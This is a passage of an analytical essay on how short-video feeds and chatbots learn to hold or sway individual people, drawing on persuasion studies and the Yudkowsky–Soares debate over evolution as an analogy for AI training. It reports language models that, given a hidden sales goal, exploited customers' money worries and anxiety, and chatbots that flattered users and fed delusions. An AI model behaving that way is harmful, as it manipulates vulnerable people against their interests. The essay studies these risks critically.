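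That choice probably makes it harder for a chatbot to target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common to annotators in general. But Meta's annotators were still ranking replies by how engaging they were, and Meta published only average gains. A few people could account for most of those gains, as they could for the small average rise in sadness among Twitter readers.

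### A customer who mentions money trouble

A chatbot may single out vulnerable people even without being trained on their reactions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as customer advisers in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

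To check that a model was responding to the vulnerability, the researchers also wrote a matching message in which the customer said money wasn't an issue. They measured how much more often the model used each customer's situation to pressure them once it had a sales goal. In the nine open-source models, this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

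Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most about 2% of replies. Jiang and colleagues also trained software to spot the exploitative replies from their text alone. It was right 79% of the time, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability it hadn't seen in training.

The customers were invented here too, so the study shows what the models wrote but not whether it would have worked. Sabour and colleagues tested real people in a 2026 experiment, which Jiang and colleagues summarise, using advisers that ran on GPT-4o and had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Another experiment, with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably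 predict how well it succeeds.

These models relied on the customer to disclose a weakness and on the business to supply a goal. A recommender instead infers from a viewer's behaviour what keeps them watching, and its scoring formula already contains the goal.

### Does knowing the person make a message more persuasive?

Experiments on persuasion have given mixed results on whether personal information gives software a large advantage over people. Jiang and colleagues' review describes three. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was as persuasive as humans in debates, and more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that personalised messages written by language models worked better than generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages tailored to each reader were little more persuasive than a generic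 message.

Larger experiments suggest that personalisation adds less to a model's persuasiveness than training or instructions do. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective methods worked by supplying a lot of information quickly, and they also made the models' claims less accurate.

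*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 paper by researchers including some at the UK AI Security Institute, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts could prepare, practise and win £1,000 bonuses. Again, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it gave. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

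So the most persuasive systems in these two projects persuaded people more through good general arguments than through knowledge of the listener. This is a serious objection to the idea that software gains power over people by finding each person's weak points.

### Why a feed might gain more from personalisation

In the experiments on tailored messages, researchers gave the model facts about a person in advance. A file on the student might list his age, sex and politics, and a language model would have to guess from general knowledge what persuades people like him. The file would not show what keeps him watching at two in the morning, whereas a recommender has a record of what has already worked on him. Similarly, in the favourite-colour experiment, knowing that a user liked red was useless until the ratings showed how users who liked red responded.

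Recommenders also get far more attempts with each person. Participants in the expert experiments averaged fewer than three conversations each, while the typical user in Luo and colleagues' Chinese study gets about 400 clips a day, or 12,000 a month, and the app records a response to each one. An experimenter who asks for someone's opinion after a conversation gets one rough measurement, too late to change what the software said.

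Persuasion experiments also measure changes in opinion, which are harder to produce than attention. A strong argument about a tax may persuade most people, which would leave personalisation little to add. Personalisation may matter more for a feed, which only has to find clips that already appeal to the viewer, because people's tastes in clips vary widely. A feed may also hold a viewer's attention without changing his opinions, so evidence about persuasion can't substitute for evidence about attention, or the reverse.

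Averages could also hide a susceptible minority in the persuasion experiments. Suppose personal details make a message ten points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, for 2% of people and no more persuasive for the rest. The average gain is then 0.2 points. If people's answers typically differ from the average by 30 points, the averages of two groups of 38,000 people would often differ by 0.2 points through chance. Even an experiment as large as Hackenburg and colleagues' could miss the effect unless the researchers knew whom to look for.

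Small average gains from personalisation are therefore compatible with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation, though this doesn't show that such a minority exists.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each individual wants, but warns that a model with information about a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could write the arguments most likely to overcome that person's resistance. It also warns that systems might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially useful directions, as the simulated recommenders did. The paper does not measure how well systems would do either of these things.

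### Feeds of generated video

A short-video recommender can show only clips that already exist. Software that generates video could in principle make a clip for one viewer, measure how long they watch and adjust the next one. Two companies launched feeds of generated video in September 2025, and neither feed is known to have done this.

OpenAI's Sora app had a TikTok-style feed of videos that users generated from typed descriptions, and users could scan their faces to appear in them. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the product has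 been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

The Sora app seems to have closed because it was expensive to run. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that it used too much computing power. She also reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had scrolled for three hours one Saturday. OpenAI is considering bringing Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

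Meta's AI video feed, Vibes, began inside the Meta AI app. By February 2026, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app, initially in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta said Vibes had strong early traction, but Kumari (2026) notes in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* that the company gave no usage figures. Users create a clip from scratch or remix one from the feed, then share it. As on TikTok, a person decides what to make, even though software makes the images.

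Elsewhere, Meta has moved closer to generating pictures for individuals. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* announced an image generator that draws on Instagram for social context. The company's AI characters can also add a picture to a conversation without being asked. Nie and colleagues report that the version that introduced this feature raised the regularity of use by 2.1%, although it included other improvements. Each picture responds to what one person has just said, but Meta judged the feature by its effect on users in general.

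Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a system that generates video for a single viewer and tunes it to that viewer's reactions. One obstacle is the computing required. To replace a typical day's feed on Douyin, a system would have to generate about 400 clips for each user, who would skip most of them within five seconds. Choosing from the more than 100 million items that Douyin's users post each day takes far less computing, and may already turn up clips close to what a generator would have made.

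## What changes when an optimizer searches each person instead of the whole species?

Natural selection, markets and short-video feeds all work by trial and error, keeping the variations that do well on some measure. Of the three, only the feed runs its trials on one person and acts on that person's results within the hour.

### Three searches

Natural selection tests gene variants across a whole population and keeps those whose carriers leave more descendants. For humans, one round takes 20 years or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare selection with AI training in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to our ancestors' genes, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

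Over many generations, selection gave nearly everyone the same drives, including a sweet tooth. Another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains that genes that make sugar taste good are much simpler than genes that build a concept of nutrition. Sweetness served as a proxy, or stand-in, for nutrition because liking sweet things usually led our ancestors to nourishing food.

Markets search for products that trigger these drives, as companies try out recipes and shops keep stocking the ones that sell. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* points out that a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives sucralose as an example of a food that people invented for its taste even though it contains no energy.

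A product usually needs many buyers to pay for itself, but a recommender can, at no extra cost, show the student a clip that would bore nearly everyone else. It gets his response within seconds.

| | Natural selection | Market | Short-video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Products | The next clip |
| Whose response counts | A population's | Buyers' as a group | One viewer's |
| Measure of success | Descendants | Sales | Watch time, likes and other responses |
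| Time for one trial | 20 years or more | Months or years | Seconds |
| What the search finds | Drives that nearly everyone shares | Products that trigger shared drives | Clips that hold one viewer |

According to Yudkowsky, our taste buds have not changed in 50,000 years, which is about 2,000 generations. The typical user in Luo and colleagues' Chinese study gets 2,000 clips in five days. A clip is a smaller step than a generation, which tests many genes on a great many people. But a recommender could respond to one person's bad month before it was over, which neither natural selection nor a market could do.

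The student's few minutes of watching are informative, though, only because the model has already learned from other viewers which tastes go together, so the feed is mostly searching for the group he belongs to.

### One clip for everyone, or ten for a few

Searching person by person finds clips that averages miss. Suppose an app has 100 viewers and 11 clips. One clip, of a puppy falling asleep, holds every viewer for 20 seconds. Each of the other ten holds a different group of ten viewers for 60 seconds and everyone else for 5.

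If the app ranks clips by average watch time, the puppy clip scores 20 seconds. Each niche clip scores 10.5 seconds, because 10 viewers watch it for 60 seconds and the other 90 watch it for 5. The puppy clip therefore ranks above every niche clip, even though each viewer would watch one of the niche clips three times as long.

A recommender that tries the niche clips on one viewer will find his niche within ten trials. At worst, he leaves nine clips after 5 seconds each before it shows him the right one. He then watches the ten clips for 105 seconds in total, when he would have watched ten puppy clips for 200. But he watches each further clip in his niche for 40 seconds longer than another puppy clip, so three of them make up the difference. Over 100 clips, he watches for about 92 minutes, compared with 33 for puppy clips alone.

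Real viewers are less consistent than this, so a recommender may need several trials to identify a taste reliably. But it doesn't need to try every niche, because people who finish one kind of clip tend to finish related ones.

Nothing in the example makes the niche clips harmful. Nine might be about lathes, bread, chess and other hobbies, and one about despair.

### Testing on the average user

Suppose the app's makers show the ten niche clips to five testers before launch. If one person in ten is susceptible to the clip about despair, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the testers is. Each person in the example responds strongly to only one niche clip, so five testers will miss at least five of the ten.

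| Share of people susceptible | Chance that five testers include none of them | Testers needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | About 3,000 |

Soares has a similar worry about chatbots. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he suggests that the people who rated chatbots' replies during training may have included nobody whom a chatbot would later drive to psychosis. Another of the book's supplements, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, puts the share of people who ever have a psychotic episode at around 3%. At that rate, a panel of five has an 86% chance of including nobody who ever has one.

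Large platforms test changes on millions of people, so their tests include many susceptible users. But averaging the results hides how those users respond. If a million people see the despair clip, 100,000 of them watch it for a full minute, but the company records an average of 10.5 seconds.

A company could fix this by looking at the spread of watch times, where it would see one group of viewers at 5 seconds and a smaller one at 60. But the carpenter's lathe clip would produce the same two groups, so the company would also have to ask the people in the smaller group how they felt or whether they wanted such clips.

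Testing for a specific harm seems to help. OpenAI built a test for flattery after withdrawing its GPT-4o update, and reported in its GPT-5 announcement, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, that flattering replies on its own test fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. However, Yudkowsky and Soares say ChatGPT was still flattering people in the middle of August 2025. Engineers can also only write such tests for weaknesses they have thought of, so they won't have one for a shared taste that a recommender uses to group people but nobody has named.

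### Warnings that people can't pass on

Most people know that eating too many sweets is harmful. Parents and dentists warn against it, and their warnings are useful because nearly everyone has a weakness for sweets.

The student's flatmate may use the same app and see football and cookery. If the student says the app makes him miserable, the flatmate has no reason to recognise the problem and may tell him to watch something else. The flatmate also can't know which clips to warn him about. People are therefore right to worry that personal feeds make it harder to warn each other.

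But a recommender that compares viewers mostly finds tastes that other viewers share. If one TikTok user in 1,000 has the student's taste for late-night sadness, more than a million people have it. They could warn each other if they knew who they were. Some probably meet in the comments under the clips, but anyone who has gotten away from such a feed is unlikely to be there.

So the warnings have to come from someone who combines many people's experiences. Amy Russell could tell only that the ADHD clips in her own feed wouldn't go away. The Washington Post had nearly 900 people's histories, so it could find that mental health clips were generally harder to clear than clips about cats. Such projects take months and can go out of date, as Mosnar and colleagues learned when they tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok.

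A warning about how the feed works stays useful longer than one about particular clips, and it applies to everyone. The student and his flatmate could both use the advice that lingering on a clip leads the feed to show more like it.

### An environment that responds

In the usual examples of an old drive responding to something new, the new thing stays the same. The soccer ball doesn't change when the goose loses interest. A man who learns that ice cream makes him feel ill can stop buying it, and the ice cream won't become harder for him to refuse.

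A feed does change in response. If the student gets tired of clips about loneliness and begins to skip them, the recommender will try other clips until it finds some that keep him watching, and those may exploit a different weakness.

But the feed also responds when he makes a sensible choice. An ice cream shop stays on the street even if he walks past it, whereas a feed will generally show him less of whatever he skips. This probably protects him less on some topics than others, as the Post's comparison of mental health and cat clips suggests.

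Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the stronger claim that such systems change the people who use them. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but influence billions of people. In another passage, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote in their slides on preferences in machine learning, he says the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to get more reward.

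Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable. Suppose a woman clicks on half the political posts she sees, from either side. Whichever side the recommender shows her, it gets about 50 clicks from 100 posts. If her views harden until she clicks on 90% of the posts from one side and 10% from the other, it can get about 90 by showing her only the side she likes. Russell also says that people with more extreme views tend to be more predictable. If so, a recommender might push people towards extremes even though it is rewarded only for clicks.

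Russell worked on the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, in which the recommender that planned ahead shifted tastes far more than the short-sighted one. So his argument applies most strongly to systems that plan ahead, or to companies that keep whichever settings raise use over months. The evidence that real feeds change viewers' tastes is still much weaker than the evidence that feeds adapt to those tastes.

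The viewer is learning too. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, says that people are in effect continuously "trained" throughout their lives, and conservatively estimates that a brain makes two updates a second. At that rate, the student's brain makes about 32 updates during a 16-second clip, while the recommender gets one new record. Brain updates and records are very different, so these counts show only that the recommender isn't the only fast learner. The effect on the student depends on what he learns. He might learn that sad clips make his nights worse, or he might learn to reach for his phone whenever he feels low.

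### How much can a feed do?

A feed has far less power over people than the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It can choose a viewer's next clip, but it can't spend their money, write to their friends or stop them from closing the app. It can also choose only from clips that people have already posted, which may not include the one that would hold the viewer longest.

How much this limits a feed depends on the supply of clips and on what people lose by watching them. People post so many clips each day that there are probably clips to suit most weaknesses. Creators can also see which of their clips do well and make more like them, so the supply moves towards whatever the recommender promotes. Attention also matters a good deal on its own, and the typical user in Luo and colleagues' study spends about 11% of a 16-hour waking day in the app.

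Software that makes video could remove the limit on the supply of videos, though people still decided what to make on OpenAI's Sora app. When OpenAI launched the app, it said it was concerned about addiction, isolation and "sloptimized feeds" (O'Brien, 2025).

Most of what a feed learns about people is also harmless, and much of it is useful. A television channel with one schedule has to pick something like the puppy, while a feed can serve people who restore lathes or who want videos in a language few people speak. Many people enjoy the app because of the same arithmetic that finds the student's weak point. If nine of the ten niche clips in the example are about hobbies, the search serves 90 viewers well and may harm ten.

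Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar defence of chatbots. They imagine a man called John who says it is wrong to flatter friends on the edge of psychosis and then does it anyway. They think nobody should give John great power, however pleasant he is to everyone else. John is more like a company whose staff know what its feed does to some viewers than like a recommender, which doesn't know that anyone is vulnerable. TikTok's staff knew this when they designed a safeguard that the company then withheld from millions of people.

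That argument is about whom to trust. Someone deciding whether to ban, redesign or leave alone an existing feed would also have to count the 90 viewers it serves well.

### Someone chose the objective

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI", meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people really want. He writes that their algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but keep them scrolling by exploiting "something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference".

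That "something" could be a weakness that nearly everyone has. People in general may find it hard to look away from a full-screen clip that starts by itself. If so, a feed that showed everyone the same popular clips would also keep them scrolling. Altman's remark supports the idea that feeds have a bad objective, but it doesn't show how much of their pull comes from searching each person.

Engineers chose the values in TikTok's leaked scoring formula, so they can change them if the objective is bad. Nobody chose natural selection's measure of success, and nobody could replace it when sugar became cheap. In the earlier example, the loneliness clip beat the football clip when each second of watching was worth 0.1 points. If the student told the app he wanted to be asleep by midnight, each second after that could count as minus 0.1. The football clip would then win by 0.25 to −2.13, and a clip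 he would swipe away at once could beat them both.

The recommender would use the same prediction, that he will watch the loneliness clip for 32 seconds, to help him get to sleep. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* proposes changes of this kind, such as a recommender that optimises partly for how a user wants to feel, by using software to filter out text likely to make people angry.

One difficulty is that people don't always know their goals or state them honestly. Well-meant features can also backfire in a system that learns from attention, as when the Chinese platform's sleep reminders led to more late-night use. And a recommender that keeps the student away from his weak point has to predict it as accurately as one that exploits it, so the company could reverse the feature by changing a minus sign to a plus.

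Companies also have reasons to keep their current objective. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, penalizing a recommender for shifting people's tastes reduced engagement, and an app that accepted such a loss alone would probably lose viewers to its rivals. A regulator could reduce this competitive pressure by requiring all large apps to change at once.

People can change a recommender's objective, but they may not agree on a better one, and viewers may resist the change. The newsletter jasmi.news, which quotes Altman calling algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", argues that companies are satisfying simple desires that people really have. For example, people say they want to leave their echo chambers, but research shows they balk at posts from the other side. The newsletter describes our failure to design feeds we are happy with as a reason to be more pessimistic about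 AI.

### Does evolution predict how AI will turn out?

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that drives which served our ancestors well can lead us astray when we meet inventions such as ice cream. This is a fairly ordinary view, and it fits short-video feeds too.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* also makes a much more contested claim about AI. Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its results, much as the recommender's training program moved the student's embedding. The paper argues that this process, like natural selection, keeps whatever works during training, so a model can end up with drives that only roughly match what its makers wanted. The mismatch may stay hidden while the model has few options. A more capable model with more options could act on those drives in ways its makers didn't want, as people's evolved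 tastes led them to ice cream.

Pope thinks this comparison fails because selection shaped the machinery for learning, and then each person learned separately. He estimates that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Most of what people had learned was lost when they died. AI developers adjust the model itself, rather than building millions of learners and throwing them away to make one small adjustment to the next generation.

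Pope also objects to the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another, because a child born today learns from today's world. He says modern people behave differently from their ancestors the way two copies of the same system do when trained on different data, so the difference doesn't show how a trained system behaves when it meets something new.

If he is right, ice cream tells us little about what a trained AI will do. But his argument doesn't make feeds any less worrying. If people are always learning from their surroundings, the student also learns from the hours of clips he watches every week, so the feed does more than trigger his existing drives.

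The post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing AI training with breeding dogs. Unlike natural selection, breeders choose the traits they want and can breed out behaviour they dislike, such as attacking strangers. The post also says gradient descent has been far better than natural selection or breeding at instilling complicated concepts.

The comparison to breeding suits a recommender well, since its engineers choose the target and see the results every day. Breeders can still choose badly. Those who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and engineers who select for watch time can get feeds that keep some people awake. Breeding is an incomplete guide to very capable AI because a breeder can watch how a dog treats strangers, but it is hard to test how an AI system would behave if it had the chance to take control from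 its makers.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the criticism of loose biological comparisons. They say gradient descent can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection can write into genes in a thousand generations, and they warn against relying on biological analogies generally. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers less evidence than readers would expect from its title.

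### A poor proxy or a goal of its own?

Feeds are evidence on one part of this dispute. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares separates two difficulties in getting AI to do what people want. One is choosing a target people would be happy to see a system pursue as hard as it can. The other is getting the system to pursue exactly that target. He thinks the second is the more pressing problem with today's AI.

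The feed is a clear case of a badly chosen target. Engineers trained the recommender to predict what holds people and rewarded it for watch time, so watch time rose. Watch time was a poor proxy for what viewers would endorse, but the recommender kept maximizing it because nothing in its score penalized doing so. People can also leave a poor proxy in place for years after they know its faults. By 2021, TikTok's staff had a name for the feeds that worried them, and the European Commission was still objecting to those feeds in 2026.

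This alone doesn't show a model acquiring goals of its own. In the leaked formula, the model only makes predictions, and the preference for long viewing comes from a number that people set. Kuaishou trains its newer system, OneRec, directly towards clips with high scores, so some of the preference ends up inside the model, but it is still the preference that the engineers asked for. Even the simulated recommender that polarised its users did so because researchers had rewarded it for clicks.

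Engineers could test whether a recommender has a goal of its own by setting the value of watch time to zero, retraining the system and looking for behaviour that the new score doesn't explain. If the recommender kept lengthening people's sessions even when this lowered its score, that would be evidence of such a goal, provided the engineers had ruled out simpler explanations, such as old data from the earlier feed. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't control the score or the training.

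Chatbots are closer than recommenders to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A chatbot can encourage someone's delusions even though it can explain why that would be wrong, while a recommender has no such knowledge. They think training gave chatbots something like a drive to flatter, comparable to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts.

Soares concedes that the distinction is unclear here. Users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery, so a chatbot that flatters may, like the feed, be doing what it was trained to do. He puts more weight on the failure of attempts to stop it, such as OpenAI's instruction to the model behind ChatGPT to stop flattering people, which he says largely didn't work. But an instruction leaves the earlier training in place, so one would expect a rewarded habit to survive to some extent whether or not the model had a goal of its own. OpenAI's later results, after it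 had also changed the training, suggest that at least part of the habit could be trained away.
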